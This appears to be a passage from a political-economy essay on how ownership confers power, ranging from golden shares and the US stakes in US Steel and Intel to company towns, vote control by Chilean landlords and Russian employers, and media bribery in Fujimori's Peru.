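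Even where the state has no shares, it has other ties to the people in charge. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to a Chinese firm's relationship with the state. According to Cheng and Lim, the paper found that only five of the 100 largest private companies had founders or controllers with no formal ties to the party or the state. Many of these ties are seats in legislatures and advisory bodies. An owner can use such a seat to lobby officials, so the tie alone doesn't show who influences whom. But officials have the stronger position when a company needs their permission, as when regulators halted Ant Group's share sale in 2020.

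The Chinese state also influences AI companies as a regulator and a customer. Local governments offer subsidies and tax breaks to firms that follow national plans, and they relax some rules to allow experiments. When officials buy AI systems, they restrict what the suppliers may do with government data. Cheng and Lim see this as a collaborative arrangement that isn't necessarily autocratic. They relied on public documents, such as company constitutions and contracts, and they don't claim to have found every channel of influence. Informal influence, such as a phone call from an official, wouldn't appear in those documents.

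Beijing may keep its stakes small for two reasons. Companies that look independent attract less suspicion from foreign governments, and private managers can move faster. A small stake may therefore be a sign that the state has little need for a larger one.

### Vetoes in the European Court of Justice

European governments kept golden shares, which carried veto rights, in many of the companies they privatised in the 1980s and 1990s. The European Commission challenged the shares in the European Union's Court of Justice, arguing that the vetoes discouraged investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital.

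Two judgments from June 2002 show what the court would accept. France had given itself the right to approve or reject anyone who wanted to own more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and to stop the company from selling control of certain subsidiaries. The court ruled against France because investors had been given no specific, objective criteria for when the government would refuse. Belgium won its case over two gas companies. Its government could oppose the sale of pipelines and other strategic assets, but only within a short deadline and with formal reasons connected to energy supply, and the companies could challenge its decision in court.

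Britain tried a different defence in 2003, arguing that its veto over BAA, which ran Heathrow and other airports, was part of the company's articles of association and that private shareholders could agree to something similar. The court rejected this because the government had approved the articles as a public authority, so the restrictions hadn't come from the normal operation of company law. Venture capital investors often negotiate vetoes too, but they can't create a company by legislation and then approve its articles.

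In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against a German law on Volkswagen. The law stopped any shareholder from casting more than 20 percent of the votes and required a majority of more than 80 percent for major decisions, so the state of Lower Saxony could block them with its stake of about 20 percent. Germany repealed the voting cap but kept the 80 percent requirement. The European Commission sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled that Germany had complied with the first ruling.

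To survive a court challenge, a European golden share therefore needs much of what a regulation has: published criteria, reasons and review by a judge. But the court developed these requirements to protect investors, and a company's customers and employees benefit only indirectly. The cases also concern special rights, so they offer little protection against a government that buys ordinary shares on the stock market and votes them like any other shareholder.

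### What Washington got from US Steel and Intel

The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel in June 2025, during a national security review of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. The government paid nothing for the share and receives no dividends. It can appoint one independent director, and US Steel needs the government's consent to cut promised investment, change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. While Donald Trump is president, the company's charter gives the power of consent to him or someone he designates. After he leaves office, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

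In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, though it intended to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Lutnick called the chief executive and said Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, according to the Wall Street Journal, and the company reversed its decision. This closely resembles Shleifer and Vishny's case of political control with private ownership of the profits. The administration could take credit for keeping the plant running, while Nippon Steel had to pay for it. The work may have been worth keeping, but no agency had to show that, and no general rule required steelmakers to do the same.

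The Intel deal is nearly the reverse, because it gives the government a large claim on profits and almost no formal control. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433 million shares for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and the rest came from a Pentagon chip programme. About a third of the shares remained in escrow until Intel met that programme's milestones, according to Dagens' *Billions gone missing?*, which summarises a Fortune investigation.

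The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it received a five-year warrant to buy about another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. By late October 2026, Intel's share price had risen so much that $20 was around a fifth of it, or less. Intel's directors can still sell the factories, but doing so would give the government billions of dollars at the other shareholders' expense, so the warrant works rather like a veto on that decision.

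In return, the government gave up the provisions that let it reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). A grant agreement can state what a company must build and what it owes if it fails, but a shareholder has to rely on informal influence or on votes, which the government largely promised not to cast independently.

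Grossman and Hart's problem of the owner who promises to stay passive therefore remains, though in a milder form. Intel could go to court if the government broke its voting agreement, but the agreement doesn't stop a president from criticising Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had already publicly called on Tan to resign, so it's hard to tell how much the stake added to Trump's influence.

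### How large the US portfolio is

By late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, from November, gives a total of 41 companies. In February, *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the money at only $10 billion, mostly for Intel.

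These figures differ partly because the portfolio was growing quickly. The Council's count had been 17 deals worth $20.9 billion in June, as WTOP News' *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026) reported. But the organisations also count different things:

- The Council counts deals, while Cato counts each company once, however many agencies invest in it.
- The Council includes the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests abroad. Cato leaves out that agency's investments because Congress expressly authorised it to buy minority stakes in 2018.
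- Cato excludes stakes in a single project. The Pentagon invested in a gallium project at an Alcoa refinery in Australia, for example, but it has no stake in Alcoa itself.
- CSIS counted federal money committed in exchange for shares. The Council also tracks deals that resemble share purchases, and about half of the deals on its June list included debt.

Cato's total rose from 30 at the end of September to 40 in late October, while the Council's rose only from 39 to 43. Cato had expanded its database, so some of its increase probably came from a fuller search. At the time of the November count, the government had completed 15 of its 41 deals, partly completed four, and announced but not completed the other 22. Some of the completed deals gave it only warrants.

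The number of companies a government has stakes in, the amount it has spent on them and the value of those stakes don't measure its control. US Steel is only one of the 41 companies in the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026), and the government's golden share in it adds nothing to the amount spent. The government's stake in Intel was worth roughly $41 billion in late October, but it comes with no board seat.

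Finding out what rights the government has can be difficult. Privately held companies, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, make no public securities filings about the government's stake, according to Fortune. A defence bill in the Senate would require the Pentagon to give the terms of its past investments to the congressional defence committees within 30 days. It would also authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037. Cato, a libertarian organisation that opposes the deals, supports the disclosure but wants Congress to reject the purchases. It cites Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, who asked which company would get a contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

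Officials may also have personal interests in these companies. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after his administration acquired its stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

Future presidents will inherit the shares, whatever the current administration intends to do with them. According to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, Doug Farrar, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that stakes in AI's supply chain could give leverage to a later president who wanted to regulate the industry. Other former Biden officials suggested that a Democratic president could use the precedent to pressure gun and oil companies. The administration has meanwhile been looking at larger targets. CBS News' *The Trump administration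 owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia.

### When free-speech rights bind a company

The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies. If a company silenced someone because an official wanted it to, a court asked to protect that person would first have to decide whether the company's decision counted as the government's. Much of the law on that question comes from two Supreme Court cases.

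The artist Michael Lebron arranged to rent a billboard in New York's Penn Station for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's politics, but Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to display it. The law that created Amtrak declared that it wasn't a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment still applied to Amtrak, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government objectives and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The court worried that the government could otherwise escape the Constitution by setting up a corporation. Lebron still lost, because an appeals court found that Amtrak's policy against political advertisements on that billboard was reasonable and didn't favour one side.

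Intel falls far short of this standard. Congress didn't create it, and the government can't appoint any of its directors. The government can appoint one director at US Steel. Even buying a majority of a company's shares might not be enough, because Congress wouldn't have created the company and judges have strictly interpreted the requirement that government control be permanent. The government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008 and acquired a right to buy 79.9 percent of its common stock. In 2017 a federal appeals court still held that Fannie Mae wasn't part of the government for constitutional purposes, because the government's control wasn't permanent, even though it had no end date.

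*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government threats, which don't depend on owning shares. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they can't coerce companies in order to punish or suppress its views. To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts consider the official's words, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo personally, ruling that the law hadn't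 been clear enough when she acted.

Under *Lebron*, a company in which the government holds only a minority stake almost certainly doesn't count as part of the government, but under *Vullo* officials still may not coerce it into suppressing speech. If the Commerce Department told Intel to stop funding a think tank that criticised the president or lose its export licences, the threat would be unlawful whether the department owned a tenth of Intel or none of it.

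A case in which the government acted only as a shareholder would be harder to judge. It might threaten to vote against a director, refuse to support a merger or decline to buy more shares. Private investors lawfully do all of these things to get their way, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided when they become coercion if the shareholder is a government. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a company's decision can also count as the government's if officials encouraged it strongly enough, but courts rarely find that this has happened.

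The person who was silenced would also have to prove what happened. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Although they had obtained a large number of messages between officials and companies, the Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the users couldn't adequately link particular removals to official pressure. In *Vullo*, by contrast, the NRA knew whom to blame because the regulator had issued public letters about it and its insurers had cut their ties. Someone whose name has quietly disappeared from a chatbot's answers would have much less evidence, and a government shareholder has ordinary business reasons to talk to the company's managers.

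A golden share gives the government more power than a passive stake, but it may be easier to challenge. When a president refuses consent under the share's terms, the refusal is his own official act. If he refused in order to punish a company for its views, the company wouldn't need to prove that he was behind someone else's decision.

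## Owners' power over employees, tenants and their votes

A company's owner can put pressure on its employees and tenants without a minister's help. She can dismiss or evict them, and people who fear this may do what she wants in matters that have little to do with their job or home. Several legal and political thinkers have concluded that owning property is a way of governing. If they are right, private owners were performing some of the functions of legislatures long before the US government bought shares in a chipmaker.

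### The right to keep people out

Roman law distinguished an individual's rule over things from a ruler's power over people. The philosopher Morris Cohen thought this distinction hides how property works. In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), he explained that the law keeps other people off an owner's land unless she consents, but doesn't guarantee that she will be able to use it. If other people need the land to live, she can set conditions for her consent, such as their labour or obedience. In Cohen's biblical example, Jacob has to serve Laban to get his daughters and cattle because Laban controls them.

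Cohen also thought that a then-recent US Supreme Court ruling against a minimum-wage law had transferred some of the state's sovereignty to private employers, who could now set wages too low to live on. Without a legal minimum, employers decided the lowest wage, until the Court reversed its position in 1937 and legislatures took back some of that power.

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the law professor Robert Hale (1923) had described the same power from the worker's side. He imagined a man with no property who needs to eat. The law allows the man to eat food only with its owner's consent. He can't grow his own or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines, so he has to work for an owner. Hale called this coercion. He applied the word equally to a seller who won't hand over a bag of peanuts for less than five cents, although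 the buyer can easily go without peanuts.

In Hale's account, workers also coerce their employers. They can refuse to work, and this threat is why they earn more than the minimum needed to keep them fit for work. The threat weakens if the employer can easily replace them with other people or with AI.

*Are Markets Coercive?*, a libertarian reply to Hale, criticizes both progressive legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives for using his argument to indict capitalism. But Hale himself insisted that calling something coercive doesn't condemn it, and he thought transferring control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would only change who did the constraining. Cohen likewise said his argument wasn't a case against private property. He wanted people to judge property by the standards they apply to any other form of government.

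The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied this to modern workplaces in *Private Government* (2017). She defines a government as existing wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if the people who take the orders have no say in it and no right to demand an explanation. By this definition most companies are governments, and according to Singer's (2017) review of the book, she considers them authoritarian. Another reviewer, Roscoe (2017), notes that she is especially concerned with the United States, where labour laws are weak. In much of the country, a private employer can lawfully fire someone for a political opinion expressed on a day off.

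Anderson isn't hostile to markets themselves. In *How employers rule our lives*, she told Lawrence that egalitarians before the Industrial Revolution imagined a market of independent people, like Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who didn't need to defer to one another. She complains that large-scale industry left most people without a business of their own, while the old language of free exchange remained in use.

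Together, these writers rely on three premises, and someone could accept one without the others:

- The law gives owners power over people by letting them withhold things that other people need.
- The people who need those things usually have to give in, because refusing would leave them much worse off.
- A power to give orders and punish refusal is a kind of government, even when it rests on a contract.

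### The employer and the grocer

Owners can withhold things from other people, but that may not amount to ruling them. *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference* accepts that owners and sovereigns both tell other people what to do, but distinguishes them by what each may give orders about. A shopkeeper, for example, can order a customer out of her shop, but she can't order him to pay for a road or fight in a war. This is a good reply to the claim that property and sovereignty are the same thing. The distinction works less well for an employer who fires people for what they say at home, because he is using his control of the job to influence something outside it.

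Those who dispute that people have to give in usually argue that workers can leave and that employers compete for them. In 2025 roughly 3 million Americans quit their jobs in a typical month. On this view, an employer who bullies his staff has to pay more to keep them, or he loses them to one who doesn't. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in a commentary published in Anderson's *Private Government*. He added that some of the rules she disliked protect other workers, as when a company fires someone for abusing colleagues online.

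Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had already rejected the idea that an employment contract creates a government. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), they wrote that a firm has "no power of fiat, no authority, no disciplinary action" different from ordinary market dealings. An employer who tells a secretary to type a letter is like a customer who tells a grocer to sell him tuna. If the grocer refuses, the customer can "fire" him by shopping elsewhere, and the secretary can likewise "fire" her employer by leaving.

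"Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization," a 1972 paper by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, explains the existence of bosses by the difficulty of measuring each person's contribution to a team. When two men lift heavy boxes into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to let the other do the lifting. Both may be better off if they hire someone to watch them who can replace either man and who keeps whatever profit is left after they are paid. On this account, workers agree to the boss's power because it makes the team more productive.

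Anderson answered that a right to leave doesn't prevent the people who stay from being ruled. She compared the grocer argument to saying that Mussolini wasn't a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is unfair to most employers, since changing jobs is much easier than changing countries, but it shows that the argument depends on how hard it is to leave.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), in which Oliver Hart and John Moore developed Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, identifies a more precise difference between a grocer losing a customer and a worker losing her job. The grocer still has his shop, while the worker loses the use of the machines, customers and brand that may have made her work valuable. Her employer keeps these assets because it owns them, whichever side ends the relationship.

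### When leaving costs too much

Competition protects a worker only if someone else wants to hire him. In a town with one mine, a miner who quarrels with the manager may have to move away or give up mining. If he moves, his wife may have to leave her job, and if the town is declining, nobody will pay much for his house. A foreign worker whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country if she loses her job.

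In tied housing, a worker's employer is also his landlord, so a worker who is dismissed loses his home along with his wages. Tied housing also weakens his main source of bargaining power, the threat to withhold his labour that Hale described, because a striker can't pay the rent for long without wages.

A well-paid job can also make a worker dependent on his employer. If he earns $50,000 and could earn the same elsewhere, a threat to fire him means little. If his next best job pays $35,000, he stands to lose $15,000 a year. An employer who pays well may therefore have more power over his employees than one who pays badly. Wage competition protects workers from this power only when several employers offer them similar pay.

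Some owners control people's livelihoods without directly employing them. Singer wonders whether the gig economy needs concepts other than Anderson's. A driver who chooses her own hours has no manager in the ordinary sense, but if she gets nearly all her passengers through one app, the company that runs it can end most of her income by closing her account.

### Pullman and Chickasaw

Company towns are a good test of both sides' claims because one owner could be employer, landlord and local authority at once. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers outside Chicago in the 1880s. By 1893 about 12,000 people lived there. The company owned the houses, the shops and the church, and it could end a lease with ten days' notice. The economist Richard Ely admired the buildings when he visited but called the system "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism".

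After a financial panic in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter on average but left rents unchanged. A federal commission later found that the rents were 20 to 25 percent higher than for similar homes nearby. The company replied that its housing was a separate business and earned less than 4 percent on the money invested. In May 1894 workers sent a committee to complain. The company laid off three of the committee's members, though it denied retaliating, and the workers went on strike.

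Nobody had to live in Pullman, as Alchian and Demsetz could fairly point out. Many employees lived in neighbouring districts, and the town's houses were better than most working families could find elsewhere. But many workers believed that tenants were safer from layoffs, and a tenant who quit during the depression had to look for a job and a home at the same time.

The workers had power of their own through the American Railway Union, which refused to handle trains with Pullman cars and stopped much of the traffic west of Chicago. Then a federal court ordered the union's leaders to end the boycott, President Grover Cleveland sent soldiers, and the strike collapsed. The company made returning workers promise not to join the union. Neither the strike nor competition from other employers and landlords had ended the company's control of the town. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that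 the company's charter didn't allow it to own a town, and ordered it to sell the property it didn't need for its business.

The US Supreme Court considered a company town in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile with streets, shops and a sewage system. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on a pavement near the post office when company officials told her to stop. She refused, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The state compared the company's right to exclude her with a homeowner's right to choose his guests.

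The Court overturned the conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the more an owner opens her property to the public for her own advantage, the more the public's constitutional rights limit her. Chickasaw worked like any other town, and its residents needed uncensored information as much as other citizens did. The company in *Marsh* lost because it was running a town, even though the government owned none of it. *Lebron* later extended the First Amendment to a company because the government had created and controlled it.

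*Marsh* comes close to accepting Cohen's view of property, but only for the rare company that owns a whole town. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that *Marsh* doesn't apply to shopping centres, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube. A company can therefore host much of a country's political debate without taking on the obligations that *Marsh* placed on Chickasaw's owner.

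### Landlords who delivered votes in Chile

An employer's power over a worker's job matters more politically if it also lets him control the worker's vote. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, explain why an employer may be able to get that vote more cheaply than a political party can. In their model, a landlord can see the harvest but not how hard each worker tried, so he offers workers more than they could earn on their own to make them afraid of losing their jobs. He can then use the same fear to control how they vote.

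Suppose a job on the estate is worth 130 to a left-wing worker, who could earn 100 working for himself. He would give up 10 to vote for the party he prefers. If the landlord orders him to vote for the right-wing party, the job is still worth 120 to him, so he obeys. A worker with less to lose may not try as hard, so the landlord may have to raise his pay a little, but by less than 10.

In the model, parties also buy votes. Suppose the left-wing party will pay up to 20 for a vote. A self-employed left-winger won't vote for the right for less than 30, the 20 he could get from his own side plus the 10 he would give up by voting against it. A landlord will sell his worker's vote to the right for 20, because the right only has to match the left's offer. The right-wing party therefore has a reason to deal with landlords.

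The secret ballot should end this trade, and Baland and Robinson tested that prediction in Chile. Many large estates relied on *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's property, often for generations. An inquilino who was expelled could become a migrant labourer. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers, so a voter had to ask for the one he wanted, and landlords commonly went to the polls with their workers. In a debate about reforming this system, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that they would have only two or three senators without it. A law passed in May 1958 introduced a single official ballot listing every party.

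Baland and Robinson studied 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, mainly comparing the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and by 16.2 points in those with fewer. The difference of 14.1 points is a rough estimate of the vote share the landlords lost.

They then compared each municipality with itself over time. In 1957, if the ratio of inquilinos to the electorate was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher, or about 15 percent of its average share. By 1965 the relationship had disappeared.

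The relationship was about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, and began to weaken in 1961, at the first parliamentary election after the reform. A gradual decline in the landlords' influence wouldn't easily explain that timing. But the right also lost heavily in places with few inquilinos, and the Christian Democrats were gaining support among rural voters at the time. The party may have appealed especially to inquilinos, although they could hardly have voted for it safely under the old system.

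Baland and Robinson also didn't know how any individual had voted, or exactly how many inquilinos were registered. They tried several assumptions about registration, and most gave similar results. The weakest result came from the assumption they considered least plausible.

The concentration of land mattered less than dependence on the landlord. When Baland and Robinson considered both, the share of land in large farms no longer helped to explain the vote, but the share of farm workers who were inquilinos, tenants living on the estate, still did. A rancher in the north might own a vast area but employ few people who lived on it. The amount of property people own is therefore a poor guide to who has the most political power.

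Buyers of land seem to have known that votes came with it. In a related paper, Baland and Robinson estimated that political benefits made up 25 percent of the value of Chilean land before 1958. According to the abstract of the published version, which Bellemare reproduces in *Land and Politics*, the new ballot lowered land prices by about 26 percent in areas where landlords had controlled votes.

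### Employers and elections in Russia and the United States

Employers can influence elections even where the law promises a secret ballot. In *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2014) surveyed Russian employers and workers around the parliamentary election of 2011. Just under a quarter of the employers had tried to mobilise their workers politically. This mobilisation was more common in companies that depended on the state for money, had assets they couldn't move, or operated where other jobs were scarce. Employers were also more likely to target the workers who depended on them most.

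Workers may not want to tell an interviewer that their boss put pressure on them. Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi describe surveys that dealt with this by using list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, see an extra item about pressure from an employer. If the average answer is 1.40 for the shorter list and 1.65 for the longer one, about 25 percent of people have probably experienced such pressure. Across the Russian surveys, workplace mobilisation affected up to 25 percent of employed voters.

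These figures measure attempts, so they don't show how many votes the ruling party gained. *Vote Mobilization at Work* reports that pressure from employers helped get Russian workers to the polls but reduced support among the wider public, which generally disapproved of the tactic. Employers pressured workers less where the media were freer, probably because people were more likely to find out.

Many of the Russian employers were doing the government a favour because they needed its money or couldn't move their assets out of its reach. The government could influence a company without owning it, as the US government can influence MP Materials through loans and price guarantees. The company could then influence its workers, even if they didn't depend on the government directly.

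Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed workers and managers in the United States for *Politics at Work* (2018). About a quarter of workers said an employer had tried to involve them in politics. Much of this was mild, such as a reminder to register to vote or a request to write to Congress about a bill that affected the company, but some employers warned that the wrong result could cost jobs. In a 2016 article, he reported that employers' efforts worked best when they gave such warnings and could monitor what their workers did. This evidence comes mostly from workers' own accounts, and those already active in politics may be more likely to remember their employer's messages.

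An employer may be able to use its workers to support a candidate without knowing how they vote. In August 2012 Murray Energy closed an Ohio coal mine for a day, without pay, so that miners could attend a rally for Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president. An executive told a radio station that attendance was "mandatory" but that nobody had been forced to go. The miners could vote for Barack Obama in November without the company knowing, but it could easily see who had come to the rally. Television viewers saw a crowd of miners behind Romney.

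### Dependence and observation

In Chile, Russia and the United States, owners had the most influence when the dependent person had no good alternative and the owner could observe or infer what that person did. Baland and Robinson use these two conditions to explain why landlords controlled votes more often than city employers did. A city worker could more easily find another job, and his employer had more trouble learning how he voted.

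An owner can sometimes put pressure on voters without knowing how each person voted. If forty estate workers vote at one polling station and the published count shows three votes for the left, the landlord knows that someone disobeyed. He can threaten to punish all forty unless they police each other.

Employers can also pressure workers with little monitoring if those workers depend heavily on them. In *Hitting Them with Carrots* (2019), Frye and his colleagues found that Russian employers with strong leverage over their workers could intimidate them without actively checking what they did, while employers with less leverage were more likely to add monitoring. Workers may not risk losing the only job in town if they think there is even a small chance of being found out.

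A reform can weaken an owner's political power by removing either condition, without taking away any property. Chile's new ballot hid the workers' votes but left the estates with their owners. Unemployment benefits, or housing that doesn't depend on a job, would have reduced what workers stood to lose by disobeying openly. Such protection matters even with a secret ballot because, as Baland and Robinson point out, an employer can still see who joins a union or a demonstration and threaten to fire them for it.

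A government that owned a town's only factory and the houses around it would have as much power over its workers as a private owner like Pullman had, and it might also be responsible for counting their votes.

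## Political effects of who owns the media

A newspaper or television owner can influence voters without employing them, housing them or finding out how they vote. If an owner tells the newsroom to ignore a scandal, millions of people may never learn of it. A secret ballot, which protected Chilean tenants from their landlords, cannot protect voters from this kind of omission.

In many countries, media owners can give their outlets orders that courts would strike down if they were laws. In 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group required the 193 television stations it owned to run segments by Boris Epshteyn, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Sinclair was free to do this as a private company, but American judges would almost certainly strike down a statute that made local stations broadcast commentary by an ally of the president.

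Researchers also know more about the political effects of owning media companies than of owning other kinds of company. Anyone can compare broadcasts from before and after a sale, and because governments publish election results by district, researchers can compare voting in places that received a channel with voting in places that didn't.

### Families and governments

Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2003), in *Who Owns the Media?*, traced the owners of the five largest daily newspapers and the five largest television stations carrying domestic news in each of 97 countries in 1999. They identified owners by their votes rather than their claims on profits. If a company owned a newspaper, they found the largest holder of votes in that company, then the largest in that holder, and so on until they reached a family, a government or some other final owner with at least 20 percent of the votes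 at every step.

On average, families controlled 57 percent of the newspapers and 34 percent of the television stations, while governments controlled 29 percent of the newspapers and 60 percent of the stations. Only 4 percent of the media companies had no shareholder with at least a fifth of the votes, which is very low even compared with other large companies. Djankov and colleagues suggest that some people will pay to control a newspaper because it brings influence and fame as well as profit, and that governments and families seek the same benefit.

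Noam, in *The Owners of the World's Media*, instead reports that governments, financial institutions and families each own about a third of the major media organisations. But his count includes telecommunications companies and covers the world's major companies rather than the top few news outlets in each country, so both results may be right.

Governments can have innocent reasons for owning more television stations than newspapers. Broadcasting is expensive to set up and was hard to charge viewers for, so private companies might not have served remote areas or small minorities. Djankov and colleagues also suggest censorship as a motive. Officials can read a newspaper before it is printed but can't check a live broadcast in advance, so a government that wants to censor television may have to own the stations. If so, these governments chose ownership because a censorship rule would have been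 too hard to enforce.

State ownership of the media was more common in autocracies. Djankov and colleagues adjusted for autocracy, income, schooling and state ownership in the rest of the economy. Countries where the state owned all the leading newspapers still scored about 0.18 lower on a zero-to-one scale of political rights than countries where it owned none. The relationship was weaker for television, perhaps because many countries with state television had private newspapers that could contradict it.

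This doesn't show that state newspapers reduced anyone's rights, because a government that wants to stay in power might both take over the press and harass the opposition. Djankov and colleagues accept that something they didn't measure could explain both. Their result for life expectancy makes this seem likely. After the same adjustments, people's life expectancy was almost ten years lower where the state owned the whole press. Newspapers can save lives by exposing a famine, but it seems unlikely that who owns them makes that much difference. State ownership of the press is probably also a sign of other problems with a government.

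A media company's official owner may not control it. One company published all five of Singapore's leading newspapers. The law let the government approve who held the company's special shares, which carried 200 votes each, and force holders to sell them. Djankov and colleagues still counted the company as private because a family had the largest block of votes. In Ukraine, election monitors found that the state channel UT1 gave the president 51 percent of its election coverage, and 75 percent of this was favourable. Inter, a private channel with a deputy speaker of parliament among its three shareholders, gave him 48.5 percent, and 73 percent of this was favourable. STB, a private channel with no such shareholder, gave him 23 percent, and 40 percent of this was favourable.

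### What Peru's intelligence chief paid

Peru's five leading television stations are also listed as entirely private in the 1999 data. That December, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence service, was paying the owners of the biggest stations to help Fujimori win a third term. Montesinos made the people he bribed sign receipts and contracts, and he videotaped the meetings so he could expose anyone who turned against him. After the government fell in 2000, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to work out what he had paid.

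| Who took the bribes | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest channels | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because many of their receipts are missing, but the gap between television and everything else is too large for that to matter. Montesinos in effect rented control of Channel 2 from its owners, who kept the station. For $500,000 a month, they agreed to let him review each day's news before it aired and not to mention any candidate for president or Congress without his written approval.

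McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. Television owners cost more to bribe than judges, and McMillan and Zoido don't think the owners' greater wealth fully explains the difference, because the channels were deep in debt. They give two other reasons.

Television owners could charge Montesinos more than politicians could, partly because he needed all of the popular channels but only some of the politicians. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so ten more would give it a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. He could have bought many others instead, so none of them could ask for much. But a single channel that he hadn't bought could broadcast a scandal to the whole country.

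The other reason has to do with how people decide whether to protest. Joining a demonstration is dangerous if few others come. Someone who learns about a crime from a friend doesn't know how many other people have heard about it, but someone who sees it on national television knows that millions have. Judges and opposition politicians depend on this too, because the government can ignore them if nobody hears what they say. McMillan and Zoido express the idea with a function V for what control was worth to Montesinos:

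V(media and judges) > V(media alone) > 0, but V(judges alone) = 0.

The bribes' size is strong evidence that Montesinos feared television, as is his claim that he met with the channels every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. It is weaker evidence that television was the strongest check on his power, because a price depends on how many people are selling as well as on what the buyer gains. Supreme Court judges may have been cheap because he needed only three out of five, even if losing the court would have ruined him.

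Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2 before these contracts, said he had refused $19 million to give the government a veto over his news programmes. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income, the interior ministry took away his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners couldn't legally own a television channel, so a judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Officially, the government had only applied an ownership rule. The move set off protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, which may explain why Montesinos preferred bribery.

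Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, which one family had controlled since 1898. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly showed a video of Montesinos paying an opposition congressman $15,000. People set up large screens in the streets, the other channels soon broadcast the video too, and Fujimori's government collapsed. This fits McMillan and Zoido's theory, but they also point out that exposure wasn't enough in Ukraine. In the same year, an opposition politician there released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

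### Advertising as payment in Hungary

Montesinos also paid media owners through the state's advertising budget. Peru's government became the country's largest advertiser, and its advertising spending rose by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999. Paying through advertising is safer than paying in cash, because buying advertising is legal and governments have ordinary reasons to do it.

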